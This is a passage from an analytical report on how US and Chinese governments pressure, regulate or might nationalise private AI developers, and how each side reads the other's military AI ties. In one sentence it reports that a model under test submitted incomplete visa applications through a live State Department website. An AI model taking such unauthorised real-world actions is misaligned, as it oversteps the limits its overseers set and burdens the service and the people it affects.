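An optimistic reader in Beijing could take the dispute as proof that American AI companies are independent. Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon, sued the government and won one of its two cases. It kept growing, and on 19 November it listed its shares on the Nasdaq. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most ever for a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A company with a commercial business this large can probably refuse more easily. The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not use it in this dispute.

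Anthropic estimates that the exclusion following its refusal also cost it billions of dollars in missed business, according to Adevărul, though no court has confirmed the amount. The estimate far exceeds the $200 million value of the contract because the designation also affected contractors and other customers. As with Google's withdrawal in 2018, the refusal was better evidence of the company's intentions than of the US government's, and this time the government was trying to remove the limits.

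A pessimistic reader would notice how little Anthropic had refused. A limit on surveillance of Americans does not protect China, and Amodei expressly supported foreign intelligence work. His objection to autonomous weapons could end once models become more reliable. He also wrote that Anthropic had "much more in common" with the department than differences. The company did not ask for limits on military planning against China or on offensive cyber operations.

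The government's response has also become harsher since 2018, when Google withdrew from Project Maven and kept its other federal business. In 2026 the president ordered every federal agency to drop Anthropic, and the Pentagon gave the company a label it had reserved for foreign adversaries. In an interview on 28 February (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026), Amodei called on Congress to set formal limits on military AI. Until it does, those limits depend largely on each company's willingness to defend them.

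The pessimistic reading seems stronger on the question that matters most to a rival, which is whether the US armed forces can get frontier AI when they want it. They lost one supplier and still had several others. But the dispute took place while several companies had models of similar quality. If one developer were far enough ahead to offer a decisive strategic advantage, the Pentagon could not simply turn to a competitor. A refusal would then be a much greater obstacle, and the government would have a much stronger reason to use the law to overcome it.

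## 2025 and 2026: government direction of private AI developers

The US government owned no part of Anthropic when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company in February 2026. A rival state that looked only at who owns American developers would miss this kind of pressure. Governments can influence which models a company releases, who may use them, who runs the company and what its researchers work on. Control over research would alarm a rival state most, because it comes closest to nationalisation.

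### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Earlier that year the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had spoken of "Manhattan Project 2" and of a race the United States had to win.

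The order requires the department to link its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models on them, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and run experiments. The work covers fields including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The programme is more modest than the comparison suggests, because the order does not make AGI the goal or give the department power to command companies. In December 2025, more than 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to take part.

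A foreign government still has grounds for caution. The Department of Energy inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratories, and some of its computing is classified. An outsider could read announcements about fusion research without learning how much of the same computing power went to weapons design.

The Manhattan Project comparison is weak evidence of hostile aims. Officials wanted to impress Congress and the public, and a government with a secret AI weapons project would be unlikely to publicly compare it to the most famous secret weapons project in history. But the comparison makes it harder for American diplomats to present the programme as purely peaceful.

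### Three weeks without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, an adapted version of its Mythos model. Three days later, according to the China specialists Wang and Gewirtz, the government issued an export control directive barring foreigners and noncitizens from using it. Anthropic responded by switching Fable 5 off for everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that the controls also covered Mythos 5. The reported reasons for the controls included possible use by foreign adversaries and the risk of jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards.

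By 2 July both models were available again, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic and the government had begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared way to rate how dangerous a jailbreak is. Wang and Gewirtz mention reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit who could use its next model. What had happened to Fable 5 gave OpenAI reason to take such a request seriously.

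The US government acted against a developer within days, without taking an ownership stake or waiting for Congress to act. However, the directive gave the armed forces nothing new, and forcing a company to build a model is much harder than stopping it from selling one.

### Shares and pressure

In June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Anthropic was staying out. In July, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) put the possible donation at 5% of the company. No frontier developer appears to have made such a deal by early December.

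A rival would learn little from a 5% stake without knowing its terms. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* counts 41 companies in which the government already holds stakes, and its rights in them vary widely. Observer's *Nvidia’s Governance Gaps* (2026) reports that the government's 9.9% stake in Intel came with no board seat or right to information, and that the government agreed to vote with Intel's board. But in US Steel, the government has a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions. A golden share in OpenAI could give the government more control than a much larger ordinary stake.

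*The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) argues that these holdings, unlike past bailouts, are bids for control with no exit strategy. Congress did not approve the investment programme, and Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that analysts consider the legal authority for many of the deals untested. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and an analyst at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, told CBS News that he expects them to investigate the stakes.

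Events at the chipmaker Nvidia suggest that the government can influence a company without owning shares in it. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Trump had called into a board meeting to press for his return, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays a *Washington Post* report that Pentagon leaders discussed the Defense Production Act as leverage, because it could make Nvidia shift production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not felt threatened. Even so, Trump had publicly helped to decide who would run a company in which the government held no stake.

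### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal checks on their models, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the people doing the checks. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’* finds that the accord seems to have no legal force. In early December, the companies met officials to discuss next steps. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) reports that they promised to set up their teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

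The accord's name could mislead a foreign reader, because "super intelligence" in American government documents now covers ordinary AI as well as the far more powerful systems Aschenbrenner had in mind. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It is a task force that coordinates federal policy and does not build AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Emil Michael of the Pentagon is one of its three vice chairs, and Hegseth is a member. The task force has 120 days to report to Trump, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, so its findings are due around February 2027.

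The Force began instructing companies almost at once. Anthropic had disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and a few days later it asked Michael to design the reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

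It is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the Force. Its charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to report breaches, which suggests that its own demand is not legally binding. The Department of Justice, however, can investigate and prosecute, and in November it announced a task force that will work with Clayton's. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the new task force's aims as coordinating enforcement and protecting American AI from misuse, including by foreign states.

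Clayton's appointment makes the division between civilian agencies and intelligence services less clear. He once led the US financial markets regulator, and he has cited financial regulators' work with industry on risk models, which suggests he has oversight in mind more than control of research. But he also oversees the intelligence agencies. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that these agencies have sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models. Testing models for dangerous abilities would also teach the agencies how they might use those abilities.

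### How China directs its developers

The Chinese government has supervised its AI companies closely for longer. Wang and Gewirtz report that it requires security assessments and tests how models handle politically sensitive subjects. To help Chinese chipmakers, it has stopped companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips. It has also restricted foreign travel by some AI researchers.

Beijing also ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. It did so even though Manus, which had Chinese founders, had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025.

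An American analyst could interpret the travel limits as a sign of secret weapons work, because governments often restrict the movements of scientists on such projects. Beijing may instead want to prevent foreign companies from recruiting its best researchers or learning their employers' secrets. The limits are good evidence that it considers the researchers valuable, but much weaker evidence of what it wants them to build.

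The Wire China reported that China's state AI fund was close to investing in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) puts the fund at $8.2 billion. An investment would make the state a part-owner of China's best-known frontier developer, though the terms would matter more than the purchase. The government also supports AI companies with subsidised computing and research.

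RAND attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to private technology firms. It also found in mid-2025 that policy discussion in Beijing focused on economic and industrial uses of AI, while discussion in Washington focused more on a race to AGI. A government can therefore direct its companies firmly without directing them towards superintelligence. RAND adds that Chinese leaders also want AI to improve their armed forces.

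### Legal powers and conversion cost

American and Chinese law differ most in who can stop the government once it decides to act.

| Power | What it allows | How quickly | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act | The government can put its orders ahead of other customers' and allocate scarce supplies | Orders can take effect within days; new production may take months | Courts, if the president exceeds the act; Congress |
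| US export controls | The government can deny a technology to foreigners | Days | Courts, but on narrow grounds |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Intelligence agencies can demand help from companies and citizens | The law sets no general waiting period | Little independent review |
| China's Data Security Law | Police and state security agencies can collect data for national security | After official approval | Security review decisions are final |
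| China's National Defence Mobilisation Law | The state can requisition civilian property, with compensation | After the state orders mobilisation | The national leadership decides |

The Defense Production Act dates from 1950. In March 2020 President Trump used it to order ventilators from General Motors, which finished 30,000 about five months later. In 2023 President Biden used it to require AI developers to report their largest training runs and safety tests, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have stretched the act by widening what counts as national defence.

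The act is better suited to chips than to models. The president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence before controlling its distribution in the civilian market. Advanced chips could meet that test, but model weights are less likely to count as scarce because anyone who holds them can easily copy them.

It is less clear whether the government could force a developer to retrain a model, and no court has settled the question. Federal rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold a version of Claude without restrictions. The government might have replied that it wanted the same product with fewer limits.

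Seizing a company outright would be harder. Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks. A president who seized OpenAI without approval from Congress would face that precedent. But a court would find such a seizure harder to reverse than that of a steel mill, because the government could already have copied the model's weights.

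Courts have less power to review export controls. American rules generally treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, and officials can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, though a company can still bring constitutional claims. The government can use these powers to block foreigners' access to a model, but not to take the model for itself.

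Chinese law puts fewer obstacles in the government's way, and a company has little prospect of persuading a court to overrule the security services. The government can also act quickly. In 2020, the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group ten days after Jack Ma, whose company it was and who had also co-founded Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators. Wang and Gewirtz write that nobody in China doubts the state would win such a struggle with companies.

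Converting civilian AI to military use is therefore probably easier legally in China than in the United States, but it may be just as hard technically. Even if the government orders a developer to cooperate, the People's Liberation Army still needs suitable data and officers who know how to use a model. The legal obstacles are greater in the United States, but the government seldom has to overcome them because most large developers have already agreed to military work.

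### The nationalisation debate of 2026

The Anthropic dispute led prominent industry figures to discuss nationalisation publicly. In March 2026 Futurism quoted Sam Altman as saying that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, warned that companies would bring nationalisation on themselves if they took white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. Karp had a commercial interest in that argument, since Palantir sells software to the armed forces.

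Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not belong to oligarchs. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he added that the owners should receive nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. The Act looks like a weak basis for this because its requisition power has lapsed, and the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property.

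In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, whereas officials with a stake in the industry would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He also fears that government control would threaten free speech. He would instead address the risks of AI through broad taxes and general regulation.

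Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End*, thinks nationalisation has already begun through government stakes, procurement and export controls. He would accept small public holdings if a separate fund owned them, with limited voting rights and no power over what models produce. He worries most that a government that owns part of a company may regulate it too gently. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, describes calls for stronger control through golden shares, which would give governments a veto when public safety is at risk.

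These writers argue about jobs, wealth, safety, free speech and American competitiveness. None appears to ask whether Beijing would feel more threatened by a nationalised AI industry, although Belfield had considered that danger in 2024, as had Katzke and Futerman. The omission matters because, if AI is a weapon of mass destruction, as Ackerman argues, a government that seized the leading companies would have acquired one. Kalash's passive fund would probably alarm a rival least, because it would keep officials from directing the developers, but he designed it to solve domestic problems.

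### Evidence of secret programmes

So far, no public document, leak or defector's account appears to reveal a classified AGI programme in either country. Both governments do classified work with AI, but a secret system for analysing intelligence is very different from a secret attempt to build AGI. China also pursues AGI openly. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with government support, states that AGI is one of its aims.

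Cost and chip supply are two reasons to doubt that the US or Chinese government is hiding an AI programme on the scale of the leading companies. RAND puts planned investment in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, at $100 billion to $500 billion. All US intelligence spending, civilian and military, came to about $106 billion in 2024. Chinese companies were already complaining in 2025 that they lacked computing power, and a large secret programme would have to draw on the same limited supply of chips.

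A smaller programme could avoid most of these drawbacks. A government might obtain a company's finished model and train it further on a classified network, which would need far less computing power than training one from scratch. Satellite images and budget figures would probably not reveal the programme, and the company could keep offering the public version to ordinary customers.

A rival should therefore draw different conclusions about large and small programmes from the lack of evidence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it starts with a 20% belief that a large secret programme exists, and expects that it would have noticed one 80% of the time. Having noticed nothing, it lowers that belief to

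(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.04 / 0.84, or about 5%.

If the observer also starts with a 20% belief that there is a small programme built on a company's model, but would notice such a programme only 10% of the time, finding no sign of one lowers that belief only to about 18%.

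## 2025 and 2026: how each rival read the other's military ties

Much of the business between AI companies and the armed forces in the United States and China is public, though each country may also have secret AI programmes. In March 2026 two Chinese ministries criticised the American military's use of commercial AI. Chinese commentators wrote at length about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and American researchers counted the PLA's purchases from private firms. These sources show how people in each country described the other's developers, but it is harder to tell from them whether anyone had ever found civilian control reassuring.

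### What Chinese officials said

On 3 March the Chinese Foreign Ministry published a reply by its spokesperson, Mao Ning, to a question about reported talks between the Pentagon and leading AI companies. The Pentagon reportedly wanted AI tools that would automatically scan China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks for flaws it could exploit in a conflict. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), Mao said that the United States had been attacking Chinese infrastructure since before AI, and that the US government "even asks major tech companies" to serve its geopolitical and military goals directly.

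The word "even" implies that a government goes too far when it enlists technology companies. If Beijing believed this, it may once have expected American companies to stay out of such work. But Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, so Beijing does not apply this standard at home. Mao also said the American threat predated AI, so she was not claiming that the companies had created it.

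The question put to Mao quoted a person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking, who called the plan a response to China and its "lack of guardrails". An American was citing Chinese behaviour to justify the use of private companies, while a Chinese official was citing the same plan as proof of American hostility, much as happens in a security dilemma.

On 11 March the spokesperson for China's Defence Ministry, Jiang Bin, answered a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI and that US forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports his warning that such choices weaken accountability in war and could lead to a loss of control over the technology. He also opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance". TRT World's *China warns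 US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* quotes a further warning, missing from Xinhua's English report, that the dystopia of the film *The Terminator* could come true.

Jiang's phrase about dominance resembles the fear of a decisive strategic advantage, but he objected to what a state might do with a lead in AI and did not discuss who owned the developers. In Xinhua's account, he gave Anthropic no credit for refusing the Pentagon, though its refusal would have supported his argument. He may have been reacting mainly to the United States' strikes on Iran, which came only days after the Anthropic dispute broke out, according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* (2026).

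Later statements varied with the state of diplomacy. In September, Mao rejected accusations that Chinese companies had copied American AI, but also called for more cooperation between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026). In October, the Commerce Ministry protested against an American order telling civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI. The ministry still hoped Washington would make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports.

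American companies had not reduced their military work in the meantime, and the Pentagon announced agreements with eight of them in May. If Chinese officials had been speaking mainly out of fear of these ties, they would probably have sounded more alarmed in September than in March.

### Chinese commentary on the Anthropic dispute

Two surveys describe how Chinese writers reacted when the Pentagon punished Anthropic. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, covers technology media, state-affiliated outlets and social media. *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, covers social media and official and semi-official outlets. Neither survey explains how it chose its articles or counts how many took each view, so calling a view "common" or "rare" relies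 on the surveyors' impressions.

Anthropic was already unpopular in China because it had cut off Chinese-controlled companies. In the week of Hegseth's ultimatum, it also accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. ChinaTalk found that Chinese social media users mostly enjoyed the irony of Washington treating such a company as a security threat.

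This reaction suggests that civilian control is an imperfect signal of peaceful intent, because a developer can be independent of its government and still be hostile to a rival state. Anthropic had defied the Pentagon more openly than any other American AI company, yet Beijing regarded it as the most hawkish of them, according to ChinaTalk.

Many commentators concluded that no AI company can remain neutral. TMTPost, a Chinese business and technology outlet, wrote that AGI had never had a "neutral zone", and that idealists who tried to balance commerce and ethics would lose to the state. Many Chinese observers also believed that China had settled this question years ago, because nobody there had pretended that companies could limit military use of their products. An American official could cite this view to support Christopher Ford's claim that Chinese companies cannot refuse the Party.

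The Atlantic Council found a similar argument, that companies may choose whether to join a defence programme but cannot dictate how the armed forces then use the technology. Several writers thought Anthropic had contributed to its own defeat, because describing AI as vital to national security had strengthened the government's case for controlling AI. One commentator wrote that the dispute had removed the "veil" of technological neutrality.

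Some writers applied an old American accusation against Chinese companies to American ones, asking how far anyone could trust American AI if Washington could compel access to it too. The Atlantic Council thinks they identified a real contradiction, but cautions that Beijing benefits when Chinese citizens see American AI policy as chaotic and American military AI as dangerous.

Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the Chinese news site Guancha, took the minority view that Amodei fears highly capable AI in anyone's hands and is not particularly hostile to China. On this reading, Anthropic could criticise Chinese companies and refuse the US military without contradiction, because it drew red lines "in both directions". This is the most favourable account of an American developer in either survey. But the column attributes Anthropic's conduct to its leaders' beliefs, which other private companies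 may not share.

ChinaTalk also has the closest thing to evidence that civilian control had once reassured people in China. It writes that many there had looked to the United States as a place where a safety-focused company could resist the state, and that this idea "has now taken a big hit". It cites Weijin Research, an independent Chinese analysis firm that had earlier described Anthropic's emphasis on safety as a commercial advantage. After the dispute, the firm wondered whether any technology company was safe in such a political environment, and saw the dispute as a warning for entrepreneurs and skilled workers.

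Weijin was writing about business conditions, however, and Chinese readers could admire the freedom of American companies without believing that the US government had peaceful aims towards China. The passage shows that some people lost faith in corporate independence, but a rival government would have to believe in more than corporate independence to see civilian control of AI as a sign of peaceful intent.

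### A Chinese academic on classified networks

Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) looks more closely at how effective American companies' limits are once their models are on classified networks. Its author, Zhang Aoran, starts with the May agreements between the Pentagon and eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Zhang points out that using several suppliers weakens each one's ability to enforce its rules.

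Google's classified contract reportedly states that the Pentagon should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. But it reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Zhang concludes that such limits can become "soft principles" that do not bind the user.

Other states have few ways to check what happens on these networks, especially when a model reaches the armed forces inside another company's software, such as Palantir's. Zhang's point about verification applies the distinguishability problem to a case where the supplier, the customer and even the network's secrecy level are public.

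Zhang mainly asks who is responsible when military AI contributes to civilian deaths, and says little about any threat to China. But Zhang's analysis includes facts that could worry a Chinese reader far more than a $200 million contract. For example, the US administration asked Congress to raise the budget of a working group on autonomous weapons from $225 million to $55 billion. A Pentagon official said that US forces had used the Maven system in strikes on Iran that involved 13,000 targets in 38 days.

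Zhang, a Chinese academic who takes American restraints seriously, has reservations about a company's power to refuse. Permanent corporate restrictions on classified systems could leave the armed forces without a tool during a mission, and would transfer some security decisions to unelected companies. But relying on the law alone could weaken safety commitments and public oversight. Zhang looks for restraints mostly in public institutions, placing more hope in Congress, the courts and procurement rules while describing the weaknesses of each.

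### PLA writing on AGI and American models

Hu Xiaofeng, the PLA scholar who had studied AlphaGo in 2016, returned to the subject of advanced AI in January 2025. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) filled a page of *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper. Rong was Hu's colleague at the National Defence University. Hu, a former major general, had designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system.

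Rong and Hu doubt the argument that, because wars result from miscalculation, better intelligence from AGI might prevent them. More accurate predictions could also make leaders overconfident and willing to gamble. They expect AGI to favour the attacker, which would make striking first the best defence, create new security dilemmas and raise the risk of war. Because nobody has used AGI in war, states could easily overestimate an adversary's capabilities. Rong and Hu end by urging readers to consider how to guard against an adversary's surprise attack with AGI.

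This resembles Katzke and Futerman's reasoning about why a state might attack a rival's superintelligence project. Rong and Hu never ask whether a company or a government would own the AGI. They treat large language models, which companies had developed, as an early form of it. Their argument depends on the technology's speed and offensive power, and would apply equally to an AGI from Google or the Pentagon.

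*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* may not represent wider PLA opinion. The notes to its English translation point out that later PLA writing turned to practical matters, such as buying and deploying DeepSeek's models, and did not visibly follow up on the article. Most Western experts also doubt that the Chinese government prioritizes AGI. Some of the confusion arises because the usual Chinese term can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". Rong and Hu avoided the ambiguity by using the English abbreviation.

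*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a wider RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), suggests that the article was unusual. The team collected more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-affiliated journals, along with officers' public statements and media reports. The writers were mostly interested in using AI to improve logistics and to speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. They worried about scarce data, officers who did not understand AI, and new openings for enemy hackers.

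The RAND researchers found little discussion of escalation, uncontrolled AI or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They treat these gaps as possible blind spots and suggest them as topics for talks between the two countries. PLA officers might fear American AGI less than American theorists assume, or they might discuss such fears only in secret. Wang and colleagues caution that academic journals may not reflect what the PLA does in practice.

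PLA researchers also measure their own progress against American commercial products. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, cite a paper from China's National University of Defense Technology which claims that DeepSeek's models take about 40% less energy to train than models in the class of OpenAI's GPT-4. Another Chinese paper recommends DeepSeek for drones partly because its model is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4. These researchers used OpenAI's model as a technical benchmark, much as officers had used AlphaGo in 2016.

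### What Americans found in PLA purchases

American researchers have used procurement records to study private companies' work for the PLA. McFaul and colleagues at CSET examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract details, and checked a sample by hand. They then looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts.

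Of these, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", companies that do not report state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions, though the state-owned companies won much larger ones.

| Supplier | Known value, 2023–24 | Share of the three groups' total | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
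| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

The category of nontraditional vendors is broader than "private company". McFaul and colleagues relied on firms' own disclosures, and think many of the vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The data also omit secret contracts, and more than a fifth of the notices don't list a contract value. It is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused the vendors' success.

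The figures are weak evidence about frontier developers. The leading nontraditional vendors were the speech company iFlytek Digital, the satellite company PIESAT and the drone maker JOUAV. Defense One (2025) gives an example of why such firms worry American analysts. A fishing crew with no military training could use JOUAV's drones and software to find ships well beyond the horizon, so a civilian boat could be used for surveillance.

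Cheung and Lau's study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, deals more directly with frontier AI. They searched a PLA procurement platform and found dozens of documents from about six months of 2025 in which buyers explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. One winner, Shanxi 100 Trust, supplies computing equipment based on Huawei chips and may work on classified projects.

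Dozens of documents is a tiny share of the roughly 4.5 million notices the platform posts in six months, at around 25,000 a day, though most of those concern other goods. PLA experts also disagree about DeepSeek's value. Some found its R1 model too large for small drones, while the more compact V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Others feared data leaks and decisions that nobody could explain.

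The documents are better evidence of the PLA's aims than of DeepSeek's. As with Meta's Llama, anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a contractor can build a military tool without asking the company. But an American official would also want to know whether DeepSeek could refuse the PLA. A contributor to a Taiwanese message board, quoted by ChinaTalk, asked whether DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would dare to tell the PLA which uses were off limits.

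The PLA's requests are also more specific about the United States than its award notices are. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 public requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Many asked for ways to detect US naval forces or counter American space systems. The PLA described sensitive needs in surprising detail, probably to attract commercial companies outside the traditional defence industry. It often wanted results within three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system.

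Probasco and colleagues conclude that looser American chip controls would help the PLA, partly because some of its requests were for Chinese language models trained on American chips. They make no exception for private Chinese developers. McFaul and colleagues worry more about overreach. They want Washington to restrict military suppliers without ending harmless cooperation. Most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in their data face no US sanctions. In remarks that CSET reproduces, McFaul's co-author Sam Bresnick said there was momentum in Washington towards a "sledgehammer approach" because that approach was easy.

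The American order of October 2026 fits that description. According to Xinhua, it covers AI from Chinese companies in general and does not exempt private companies that have no military customers. Security officials may have feared that Beijing could obtain data from any Chinese AI company, so the order does not show that Washington regards all of them as part of the PLA.

A Chinese analyst who applied CSET's method to the United States could reach a harsher conclusion. The PLA's disclosed AI contracts totaled $535.5 million over two years, spread across more than a thousand suppliers. In two months of 2025, the Pentagon gave four frontier developers awards worth up to $800 million in total. The comparison is rough, because the Pentagon may spend far less than the ceiling and the PLA's secret purchases are unknown. Still, in the public record, American frontier developers have more direct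 ties to the U.S. military than DeepSeek has to the PLA.

### Three explanations

Defence work may have damaged a signal that had reassured the rival, confirmed what the rival already believed, or made little difference because the rival had been watching capabilities all along. These explanations make different predictions about the rival's views before the contracts and its reaction to them.

| Explanation | Before the defence contracts | After the defence contracts |
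|---|---|---|
| Erosion: a working signal lost its effect | The rival sees private developers as less threatening than state ones | Alarm rises with each contract and falls when a company refuses one |
| Confirmation: the rival never believed the signal | The rival already treats companies as arms of the state | The rival cites contracts as proof and dismisses refusals |
| Capability: ownership hardly matters | Attention follows the performance of AI systems | New models cause more alarm than new contracts |

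Erosion has the weakest support. ChinaTalk's remark about lost hopes supports it, and Mao's complaint that Washington "even" enlists technology companies supports it slightly. The column that described red lines in both directions shows that a refusal could improve a Chinese writer's opinion of an American company. But none of these sources shows that anyone in China had felt safer because private companies were building American AI.

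No known Chinese source, from before or after 2024, describes the private ownership of American AI as reassuring. This absence is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chinese writers have little to gain by praising American restraint and censors might remove such praise. The surveys also cover what people wrote during a dispute, when few would have described what they had believed five years earlier.

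The commentary on Anthropic fits confirmation better. Writers who say that a neutral zone never existed, or that the dispute removed a veil, are saying that the Pentagon's behaviour revealed something that was always true. Hindsight may have influenced them, though, since people often claim to have expected events that surprised them. Xiao's finding that PLA researchers saw private companies' capabilities as an extension of the state's is stronger evidence, because it rests on Chinese military texts from the time.

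On the American side, it is easier to show that new evidence confirmed existing distrust. Ford's argument and the chip controls both came before 2023, when CSET's procurement data begin, so the data could hardly have caused Washington's distrust, but they gave officials better evidence for it. Cheung and Lau write that, given military-civil fusion, the PLA's use of DeepSeek was only a matter of time.

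PLA writing gives the most support to the capability explanation. Rong and Hu fear a surprise attack with AGI, no matter who builds it, PLA researchers compare DeepSeek with GPT-4, and PLA buyers look for ways to counter American ships and satellites. However, officers who write about weapons are likely to discuss what a technology can do, even if their political leaders care about who controls it. Capability alone also does not explain why Chinese officials complained about particular uses of AI, such as scanning power grids.

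The explanations can all be true of different people. A technology investor in Shanghai might have lost faith in American corporate independence, while a party official never believed in it and a PLA engineer gave it no thought. The investor's loss of faith would matter least to a decision about war. No public source shows what Xi Jinping or his closest advisers believe about the ownership of American AI, or what American leaders privately think about DeepSeek.

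A researcher could test the explanations by extending Xiao's method to later events. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when it still banned military use, and received its Pentagon award in June 2025. If PLA articles on American military AI increased sharply after ChatGPT's release but hardly changed after the award, capability would be the better explanation. A sharp increase after the award would favour erosion, provided that earlier articles had described OpenAI as separate from the American military. If they had already described it as part of American military power, the award would have confirmed what their writers believed.

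## What would make civilian control believable

Civilian control alone is a weak signal, because a state that wanted dominance might also leave AI to companies. To be more convincing, a government would have to add commitments that a state seeking dominance would refuse to make or could not later escape. Patell and Guest use game theory to work out which commitments could reassure a rival when one state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

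### A model of restraint

The model has two players, a leading state and its rival. The leading state is either restrained, in which case it would gain nothing by dominating the rival, or aggressive, in which case it would gain a great deal. It knows its own aims, while the rival can only estimate them. The game has three steps:

1. The leading state chooses how costly a signal of restraint to send, if it sends one at all.
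2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive attack, which would end the game.
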